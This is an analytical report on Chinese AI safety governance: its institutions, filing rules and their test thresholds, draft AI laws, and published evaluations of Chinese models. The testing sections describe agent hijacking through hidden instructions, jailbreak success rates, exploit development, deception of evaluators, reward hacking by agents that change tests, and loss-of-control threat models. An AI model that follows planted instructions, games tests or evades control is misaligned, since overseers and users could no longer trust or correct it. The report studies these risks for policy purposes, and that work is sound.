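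CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CCID, an industrial development centre under the industry ministry, is also a member, though it has little to do with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development interests. The association's name reflects a similar compromise, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

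As of June 2025, CnAISDA represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test models, though some of its members ran their own tests. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear, and its listed address and phone number were Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a place in global talks. They expect any effect on domestic policy to come from the prestige its members gained, which is plausible but hard to check.

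Other experts want the state to have stronger powers. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed letting the State Council suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. In November 2025, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures that could halt dangerous experiments. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

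### Can the shared risks be separated from political control?

Alex Colville of China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers were imagining a convergence with China. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge, which Singer saw as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Colville found that ten of the 17 had also helped write the standard that puts core socialist values first. He concluded that the companies probably understood "safety" in the pledge much as the standard defines it.

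His second objection is harder to answer. He argues that key parts of the official view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Some lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to control information, so a model that passes Beijing's political tests could increase a risk that safety work is meant to reduce.

Supporters of cooperation can answer that countries can work together on one risk without agreeing about all of them. A test of whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent gives the same result whatever the tester thinks about Taiwan. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI and has an interest in such cooperation, says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently. Framework 3.0 partly supports him. Its passage on models that deceive evaluators contains nothing specific to the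 Communist Party, and a foreign safety institute could adopt it almost unchanged.

Political content control is harder to separate from the risk of losing control of a model inside China's institutions. The CAC is responsible for political content and would also play a large part in judging whether a model could escape control. A developer preparing for a CAC review has a strong incentive to work hardest on the test it is most likely to fail. CAICT's report found that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks.

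Sheehan and Singer describe a Chinese Communist Party that fears AI could escape human control, including the party's own. This gives officials a selfish but probably dependable reason to prevent loss of control. But a method for keeping a model under human control may also help keep it politically obedient. Foreign governments can share a test for nerve agents or a warning about an escaped model with little political risk, but they should be more careful about sharing techniques for controlling what a model says.

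### Duties, staff and money

Chinese authorities have so far responded to catastrophic risks mostly with statements, though they are beginning to assign staff and set the first duties. They have already regulated political content. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, and the assessments in those rules dealt mainly with politically sensitive output.

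The early frameworks led to China's first national standards on AI security in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that these standards addressed current harms, not emerging frontier risks. The May 2026 agent policy goes further by telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety.

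TC260 now has a working group on AI safety. It has published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the threats are practical problems, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the proposed remedies include limiting an agent's autonomy and giving people ways to intervene.

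Testing has not always kept up with the documents. CAICT's safety benchmark began in April 2024 with questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that by the first quarter of 2025, CAICT was reporting only on hallucinations, or false statements by a model. But CAICT was still testing for serious risks later that year, when it checked 15 Chinese coding models for cyber misuse and other faults.

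After the release of Framework 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed routine professional testing to check safeguards and find hidden backdoors in open-source components. His remarks appear in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on 央广网, the state radio broadcaster's website. The officials and experts interviewed there describe a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks, but they don't mention a budget for it.

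## How do China's AI rules work, and do they cover catastrophic risks?

China has no general AI law. It regulates AI through narrower rules, each written for a kind of service that had begun to worry officials. Most apply only to services offered to the public.

### The binding rules

The main rules, in the order they took effect, are:

- Recommendation algorithms (March 2022): Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and those that could sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the CAC. A platform that refuses to correct a violation can face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000).
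- Synthetic media (January 2023): Companies whose tools generate or alter faces, voices and other media must verify their users' identities and label content that could mislead people. Penalties come from existing laws.
- Generative AI services (August 2023): The provider is responsible for what its model produces. It must complete a safety assessment and a filing before it opens a service that could sway public opinion, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.
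- Content labels (September 2025): AI-generated content needs a label that people can see and a hidden one inside the file, in the formats set by a mandatory national standard. Penalties again come from existing laws.
- Revised Cybersecurity Law (January 2026): A new article promises state support for AI research and better monitoring of risks. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, it creates no new duties for AI developers, although the revision raised the law's top fine for serious security failures to 10 million yuan.
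- Human-like interaction services (15 July 2026): Companies that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as AI companions, must intervene when a user is in danger. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

The fines are small for a company the size of ByteDance, so the CAC's power to refuse or suspend a service is the stronger threat. Enforcement has mostly dealt with everyday abuses. The law firm Bird & Bird's bulletin *China TMT* (2025) reports that Beijing's market regulator handled its first case of an advertiser using AI to forge images of celebrities. The CAC has also renewed its campaign against "chaos" in AI applications and widened it to newer security risks, according to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks*.

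The rules also tend to soften between draft and final text. The draft on human-like services required companies to have a person take over the conversation in an emergency such as a suicide threat. Concordia AI notes that the final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. It also exempts tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The CAC dropped what companies would have found hard to do at scale, but it made protections for children stricter in the same revision, so it was not simply giving in to industry.

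### Filing a public chatbot

The 2023 rules on generative AI contain the procedure that matters most for safety. Suppose a company wants to open a text chatbot to the Chinese public. If it builds on a model that another company has already filed, it usually needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office of the CAC. If it offers its own model, it goes through the full procedure:

1. The company checks its training data, writes its test questions and assesses the service, either by itself or with the help of an outside tester.
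2. It sends the provincial office an application with the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for its data annotators, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the application, tries out the model and passes the case to the CAC in Beijing for a decision.
4. If the CAC approves, it publishes the filing, and the company can open the service and display its filing number.

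The company's assessment follows the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard drafted under TC260 that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports filing, so a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it.

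Its 31 risks fall into five groups. The first two are violations of core socialist values (eight risks, including terrorism) and discrimination (nine). The rest cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive fields such as medicine.

The first tests concern the training data. Before the company collects data from a website, supplier or open dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. After collection, it repeats the check with the same limit and then filters all the data. In the standard's reference method, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% must be clean.

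The company then needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out bad answers. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subject of the remaining 870. The company must update the bank every month.

It also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot has to give acceptable answers about politics to pass, and can't just refuse to discuss it.

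Suppose the company draws the smallest samples that the standard allows and gets these results:

- People check 1,000 answers and find 930 free of the listed risks. The minimum is 90%, or 900.
- Software checks another 1,000 answers and finds 945 acceptable. The minimum is again 900.
- The chatbot refuses 284 of 300 forbidden questions. The minimum is 95%, or 285.
- It refuses nine of 300 harmless questions. The maximum is 5%, or 15.

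This chatbot fails by one answer because the reference method requires it to meet every threshold. The company would probably retrain it or add a filter and then test again. The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on bad sources are in the standard's main text, but the refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so regulators have some room to accept a different test.

### What a pass shows

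A pass shows that the chatbot usually avoids content that Chinese regulators don't want, but the chatbot could still produce something very dangerous. Up to 100 of 1,000 sampled answers can contain a listed risk, and the standard counts a breach of business ethics the same as praise for a terrorist attack.

A model could even fail completely on one subject and still pass. If the company writes only the minimum of 20 terrorism questions for its bank of 500 forbidden questions, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model that answers all 12 and refuses everything else scores 96%. In the larger bank, where the minimum is 50 terrorism questions out of 2,000, failing all of them would lower its score by about 2.5 percentage points. The thresholds don't guarantee that anyone will notice the problem, though the provincial office might in its own trial.

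An average is a reasonable measure for harms that grow with the number of bad answers, such as insults or false medical claims, but one complete answer to the wrong person could be enough for CBRN misuse.

The 31 risks do not explicitly include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control. A recipe for a nerve agent would probably fall under a catch-all item in the first group, which covers content that other laws prohibit. But a company can meet the standard without writing any questions about nerve agents.

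The standard also requires a chatbot to refuse obviously extreme questions and requests for illegal content, and to answer all others. This could discourage developers from being cautious about biology, because many questions that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous look like ordinary research questions. A developer that refuses them as a precaution goes against the wording of the standard. The tests would be unlikely to detect these refusals, though, because the test questions that a chatbot should answer don't have to include any science.

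Refusal tests are also limited when the danger is serious, because they show only how a model's safeguards respond to a direct question. A dangerous-capability test measures how much the model could help a determined person who gets past those safeguards. To find out, testers may try to trick the model, give it tools or remove its safeguards altogether. The standard requires none of this, although it includes instructions for companies to look for hidden backdoors and guard against malicious inputs.

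The tests also don't cover autonomous behaviour. They score single answers, but an AI agent can write harmless sentences while it deletes files or attacks a server. In its first results for 2026, CAICT found that agents running on personal devices rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Finally, the standard doesn't cover models that a lab uses only internally. One clause directs companies to separate the systems that train a model from those that run it, but its stated purpose is to prevent data leaks and improper access, not to contain a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights is also outside the main rules. Concordia AI reports that a group of Chinese lawyers and company experts, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that Chinese regulation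 exempts both research and open-source release. The group generally favoured this approach but wanted more caution with frontier models.

One new rule applies before release. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other bodies told companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that condition. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous training run, but its members will often work for the organisation proposing it. Concordia AI expects the rule's effect to depend on supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute still had to write.

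### New standards for agents

TC260 has started to work on some of these gaps. In March 2026 it set up an AI safety working group, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The vice-chairs come from a research institute of the police ministry, a state centre for security testing, the national cybersecurity emergency team and CAICT. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Most of the information available in English about the group comes from Concordia AI, which has since joined it.

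TC260's priorities for 2026, published in April, include agent safety and guardrails (filters and monitors that check what goes into and comes out of a model). The others are grading AI applications by risk, assessing how mature a company's safety work is, human-like services, and data protection. The list does not include dangerous-capability tests for frontier models.

A popular agent program called OpenClaw helped make AI agents a higher policy priority. It spread so quickly in China in early 2026 that the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings. One concern was that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak its user's data. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the program safely. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed voluntary commitments on agent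 safety in early February.

TC260's report on agents, published that spring, proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority for the next one or two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first. Others would cover how to test agents, how they connect to each other and how groups of them work together. Along with the mandatory standard on agent safety that officials have begun to draft, these could become the first Chinese technical rules for testing what an AI system does as well as what it writes. They will help against loss of control only if the tests for unauthorised behaviour check whether an agent resists being shut down, as well as whether it does things like leak a customer's address.

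TC260's other recent documents are weaker. Its September 2025 guide to AI emergencies sorts incidents into four severity levels and tells companies to report significant ones to regulators. It covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, but has no category for a model its operators can't control. TC260's May 2026 ethics guidelines call for human leadership over AI systems, but the World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they impose no duties.

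CAICT went further in February 2026, when it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark. However, the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and a company doesn't need to pass the benchmark to file a chatbot.

### The general AI law

The Chinese government has talked about a general AI law for more than three years without publishing a draft. It announced the plan in June 2023, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the American research group FAR.AI. Later legislative plans used vaguer wording. In March 2026, the standing committee of China's legislature promised only "further research" on AI legislation, according to *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026), an article from the state-run China Daily.

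The State Council sounded more eager in May, when it promised in its annual plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, repeated the promise at a press conference, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). But none of the 14 draft laws that the plan listed for submission to the legislature that year was an AI law, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). After the economic planning agency's press conference on the new five-year plan on 3 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China would speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation and that the country still had no unified national AI law.

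Zhang Linghan, a law professor who leads one of the expert drafts, denies that the effort has stalled. She argued in 2025 that the new wording pointed to a broader strategy, in which the government also adds AI provisions to other laws. Her example, cited by Concordia AI, was revising the Road Traffic Safety Law to deal with assisted driving. An amendment to that law is among the 14 drafts in the State Council's plan, which fits her account. Other legal writers don't want a general law yet. Two articles in state media in April 2026 said conditions were "not ripe" or that a systematic law was "not advisable", because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

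Scholars have meanwhile written several complete drafts. These have no official status, though their authors often advise the government:

- A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In 2026 it outlined a new version that would make developers monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control, with similar duties for agents.
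- Zhang's group, based at the China University of Political Science and Law, has called for safety standards for frontier technology, emergency procedures and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks.
- A group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026 that leaves most details to later regulations. It would ban some uses, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk list is mostly about familiar fields such as courts, hiring and health care, but also includes systems whose scale or automated decisions could cause systemic risk.

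A 2025 update to one expert draft added protections for whistleblowers, which Concordia AI highlighted as a main change. These protections could matter as much as any test, because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a dangerous internal model. More expert drafts followed in October 2026, according to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The scholars' growing interest in extreme risks makes a future bill more likely to mention those risks, but it is weak evidence of when the government will publish one.

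### Comparison with Europe and California

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. California's frontier law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly covers catastrophic risk. It defines this as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

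| | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with more duties for the most powerful | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute, with more duties for the largest companies |
| Approval before launch | Yes | No | No |
| Catastrophic risks | Not named in the filing standard | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Large developers must publish how they assess and limit them |
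| Internal use | Outside the filing system | Risks from development count if the model reaches the EU market | Large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Main penalty | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

### Strict about the wrong thing?

China regulates public chatbots more strictly than California does. A company in California can launch a model whenever it chooses if it publishes the required documents, while a Chinese company has to wait for an official decision. China's requirements for training data and refusals are also unusually specific. But CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models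 so quickly. Under the standard, a company only has to repeat its own assessment after a major update.

The objection that China regulates the wrong thing is also largely right about catastrophic risks. A model could be very good at designing pathogens and still pass every test in the standard. Europe's and California's laws name the right risks, but they shouldn't get too much credit for that, because they rely heavily on developers to assess their own models and neither gives a regulator a routine chance to block a model before launch.

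China could combine its power to refuse a launch with tests for more dangerous risks. *AI Policy in China* suggests that regulators worried about biological weapons could ask developers to add tests for these to the assessments they already submit. This wouldn't require a new law or agency, and companies already know the procedure. The CAC would need experts who can judge the results, and it would have to stop averaging serious failures with minor ones.

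Testing models before public launch would work better against misuse by the public than against loss of control. A biological weapons test at that stage still comes before most people can use the model. But a model could escape or sabotage its developer's systems before launch, so tests for those dangers have to come before the lab starts to rely on the model internally, which the filing system doesn't require. California at least requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use. China could start by requiring labs to notify regulators when they first use a model above a certain level of capability to do their own research.

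## How safe are Chinese models, and what do their developers do about it?

Chinese law leaves most testing for catastrophic risks to the companies that build the models. The rules for frontier models don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government", according to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan quoted in ChinAI (2026).

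How safe a Chinese model is therefore depends a lot on who made it. Most Chinese models in published tests have had weaker safeguards than the best American ones. But the gap varies by model and type of danger, and at least one developer appears to have narrowed it between 2025 and 2026.

### Promises and disclosure

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were among the 17 companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024. Their promises included setting up safety teams, red-teaming their models and being more open about them. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignores them risks little more than embarrassment.

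Their record on openness since then is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies, credited Zhipu (Z.ai) and Elon Musk's xAI in December 2025 with sharing more about how they assess risks. But its reviewers found that companies' disclosures left out important risks and that outside reviews were far from independent.

DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the institute's questionnaire for the July 2026 edition, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades rest largely on public documents, so a company that does good safety work in private can score badly. The institute has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks. Still, DeepSeek and Alibaba had promised more transparency, and answering a questionnaire is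 an easy way to provide some. The reviewers gave the whole industry its lowest marks for preventing a loss of control.

Chinese developers don't consistently publish safety tests when they release a model. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for cyber capability, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two cyber benchmarks before releasing the weights. Those scores measure how well the model can attack software, but not whether it will refuse requests to do so.

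### Yellow lines and red lines

A frontier safety framework is a more demanding kind of promise, in which a developer sets out the tests and protections it will use as its models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year.

The best-known Chinese framework comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published it in 2025. It covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the authors consider intolerable. A model can therefore be in one of three zones:

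- Green: The developer can release the model routinely but should keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: The developer should strengthen the protections and control how people use the model.
- Red: The developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

If testers find that a new model can do enough of a cyberattack to cross the yellow line but not the red one, the developer could offer it only to vetted customers and monitor how they use it. The developer loses that control once it releases a model openly. For an open model, the yellow line is therefore the last good opportunity to act, and the developer has to run the test before release.

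In the laboratory's first round of tests, every model was in the green or yellow zone. That result is now out of date because models have become much better at cyberattacks. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, also proposes ways to reduce the risks. But neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI can make Alibaba or DeepSeek stop at a red line.

### What developers changed in 2026

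On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

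The delay was an improvement on the release of GLM-5.2. It helps most if the security partners use the two weeks to find and repair flaws in common software, because those repairs last, while stronger refusals can be removed from a downloaded copy.

Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, a skilled group with enough chips could have attempted similar training even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3's weights.

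Concordia AI reported three more changes in October: a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, and work at DeepSeek to reduce reward hacking by agents.

ByteDance keeps its models closed, so a safety department there can adjust filters after launch and cut off users who abuse the service. The department's value will depend on whether it can also delay a launch. Moonshot introduced its curbs about three months after British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting cyberattacks. The curbs can't affect the copies of K3 that people have downloaded since July.

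Reward hacking means a model gets a high score in training by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might change the tests its program is failing rather than fix the program. The escaped model in TC260's latest framework was also trying to improve a test score, so preventing reward hacking could help prevent a loss of control. DeepSeek has a business reason to work on this too, because customers don't want agents that fake their results. That makes the work more likely to continue, but DeepSeek might put less effort into preventing cheating that customers never notice.

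### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and GLM

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Two of the safety results became widely known:

- Agent hijacking: An attacker hides instructions in an email, website or file that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow them. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
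- Jailbreaking: A user words a request so as to get around the safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI had an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the study as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Politics may also have delayed earlier results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do.

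However, CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that an American model of similar ability cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2026 report covered capability and cost but gave no results for safeguards.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards in its July 2026 assessment and found that no publicly known hijacking attack succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones.

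In CAISI's tests of cyber misuse, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 written requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that required an agent to develop a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) and had no obviously malicious wording. Some willingness to help with such tasks is reasonable because security professionals do the same work legitimately, but criminals may also be able to get help just by not mentioning their purpose.

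GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed wrong answer counted as a worse failure than a short correct one, though the correct one could be more useful to someone making a weapon.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Britain's AISI worked with CAISI on the July 2026 test of Kimi K3. Before 2026, AISI's published tests had covered only American systems, according to Just Security. AISI's involvement makes the result harder to dismiss as American advocacy, though Britain is a close US ally.

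UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. K3 scored 32% on the exploit benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven of ten. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

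The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders, didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target. In an earlier study, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions tested seven models in 2025 on attacks against real defences, and none got past them, according to Concordia AI. Models have improved since then, but completing an undefended simulation doesn't prove that they can now beat those defences.

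The joint test compares how well Chinese and American models can attack, not their safeguards, because the testers turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. The finding about safeguards applies only to K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap in ability. If so, K3's low score on the hardest exploits isn't a sign of caution by Moonshot, and a later model could overcome that limitation with the same safeguards.

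### What Chinese testers found

CAICT has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models, since it answers to the industry ministry and works with an industry alliance to recruit companies for its tests. In July 2025 it tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Concordia AI reports that CAICT rated two of the models high risk, nine medium risk and three low risk, and put only one in the best category.

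People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In 9.5% of cases, the output could do real harm without changes. When CAICT used more advanced attacks on the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

These figures are probably the strongest evidence that safeguards on Chinese models were weak in 2025. CAICT and CAISI answer to rival governments and reached the same conclusion within a few months of each other. But CAICT tested no American models, so its numbers don't show that Chinese safeguards were worse than foreign ones. It also kept most of the detailed results anonymous, according to ChinAI, so a company choosing a coding model couldn't tell which two to avoid.

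Some of CAICT's other findings mix safety with political control. In a test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on "sensitive" categories, which it called a new kind of content risk. It also reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model tripled under attempts to manipulate it. CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July 2026, after which it would award certificates and publish results. A certificate may encourage a company to improve its model, but the weakest developers can choose not to take part.

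Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor runs the same tests on Chinese and foreign models, covering cyber, biological and chemical misuse and loss of control. For each risk, an index combines a model's dangerous abilities with how safely it behaves, so a higher index can mean a more capable model, a less safe one or both. The first report, in 2025, covered models from 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the highest index so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control.

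OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models remained low-risk throughout. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then improved in some areas, while those from xAI, an American company, got worse.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. One possible reason is that developers can train a model to refuse a known type of request, but it is harder to tell whether the model will behave honestly when nobody is checking. Customers and regulators are also more likely to notice a bad answer than a hidden tendency to deceive.

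Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the monitor in Shanghai on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold, a much larger increase than in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. But a new version can change both the scale and the set of models, so the old and new numbers may not be comparable.

Concordia AI also has a stake in these findings. It helped write the Shanghai framework and promotes international cooperation, which is easier to defend if every country's models are becoming dangerous. But it also found that GPT and Claude were consistently safer than several Chinese model families, which is unflattering to its Chinese partners.

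### The CNAS review

In his June 2026 review for the Center for a New American Security, Remler used cyber scores from Concordia AI and CAISI and reached a more hostile conclusion. He writes that Chinese developers "systematically underinvest in guardrails for cyber-relevant outputs" and that capable Chinese models are recklessly permissive by default. He wants the US government to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, so a finding of serious danger supports that proposal.

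Remler's examples don't fully support a claim about all Chinese developers. He writes that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5 "despite matching their technical capabilities". But R1 is about ten months older than Opus 4.5, and his own chart of cyber scores shows a widening gap between the countries. He also repeats CAISI's hijacking figure for DeepSeek, which came from models that were already about a year old. CAISI's more favourable results for GLM-5.2 came out a month after his review.

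Remler argues more convincingly that the US government should measure what Chinese models can do in absolute terms. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if an American model could do it faster.

### How much of the gap is really about safety?

The largest gap in these studies is between 94% and 8%, in CAISI's 2025 jailbreaking test. Model age, open release and the choice of test could each explain part of it.

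The models' ages explain little of the difference in their results, since DeepSeek released R1-0528 in late May 2025, within a week of Opus 4 and less than three months before GPT-5. DeepSeek may still have been behind in safety methods, as it was in capability. GLM-5.2's better result about a year later supports this. But CAISI used different requests in the two studies, and GLM-5.2 was made by a different company, Z.ai, so the comparison doesn't show how much DeepSeek has improved.

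Open release could matter more, because closed models can have filters around them that a downloaded model lacks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the developer's service. The test therefore left out any filters DeepSeek adds there. But one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is also open. If the 8% is a simple average of the four American models' rates, those rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss can't have responded to more than 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. In that case, at least 62 points of the 86-point gap remain when DeepSeek is compared with gpt-oss.

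CAISI's summary doesn't list the American models in the average. If gpt-oss was left out, this calculation is invalid. But TechRepublic reports a range of 5% to 12% for the American models when testers used public jailbreaks. If that range includes gpt-oss, open release explains almost none of the gap.

The choice of test probably affects the size of the gap more than its direction. Developers can train their models to resist well-known jailbreaks, so results on those may be a poor guide to how the models handle new ones. GLM-5.2's safeguards, for example, would look strong in a study that used only CAISI's 30 written cyber requests and absent in one that used only the ten exploit tasks. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and the American models faced the same kind of attack, so the choice of test alone can't explain why R1-0528 did so much worse.

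The more recent gap in biology is harder to divide between training and filters, because CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any extra filter. This comparison fairly reflects what users get, assuming that people who download GLM-5.2 don't add a filter, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model less carefully. CAISI could find out by turning off the American filters, as it already does when it measures capability, or by adding the same filter to all the models.

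### Nationality, resources or open weights?

A developer's nationality alone is a poor explanation for how safe its models are. Chinese models differ widely in safety, and xAI, an American company, has also done badly. China's filing rules probably have some effect, though, because they reward work on political content more than work on catastrophic misuse.

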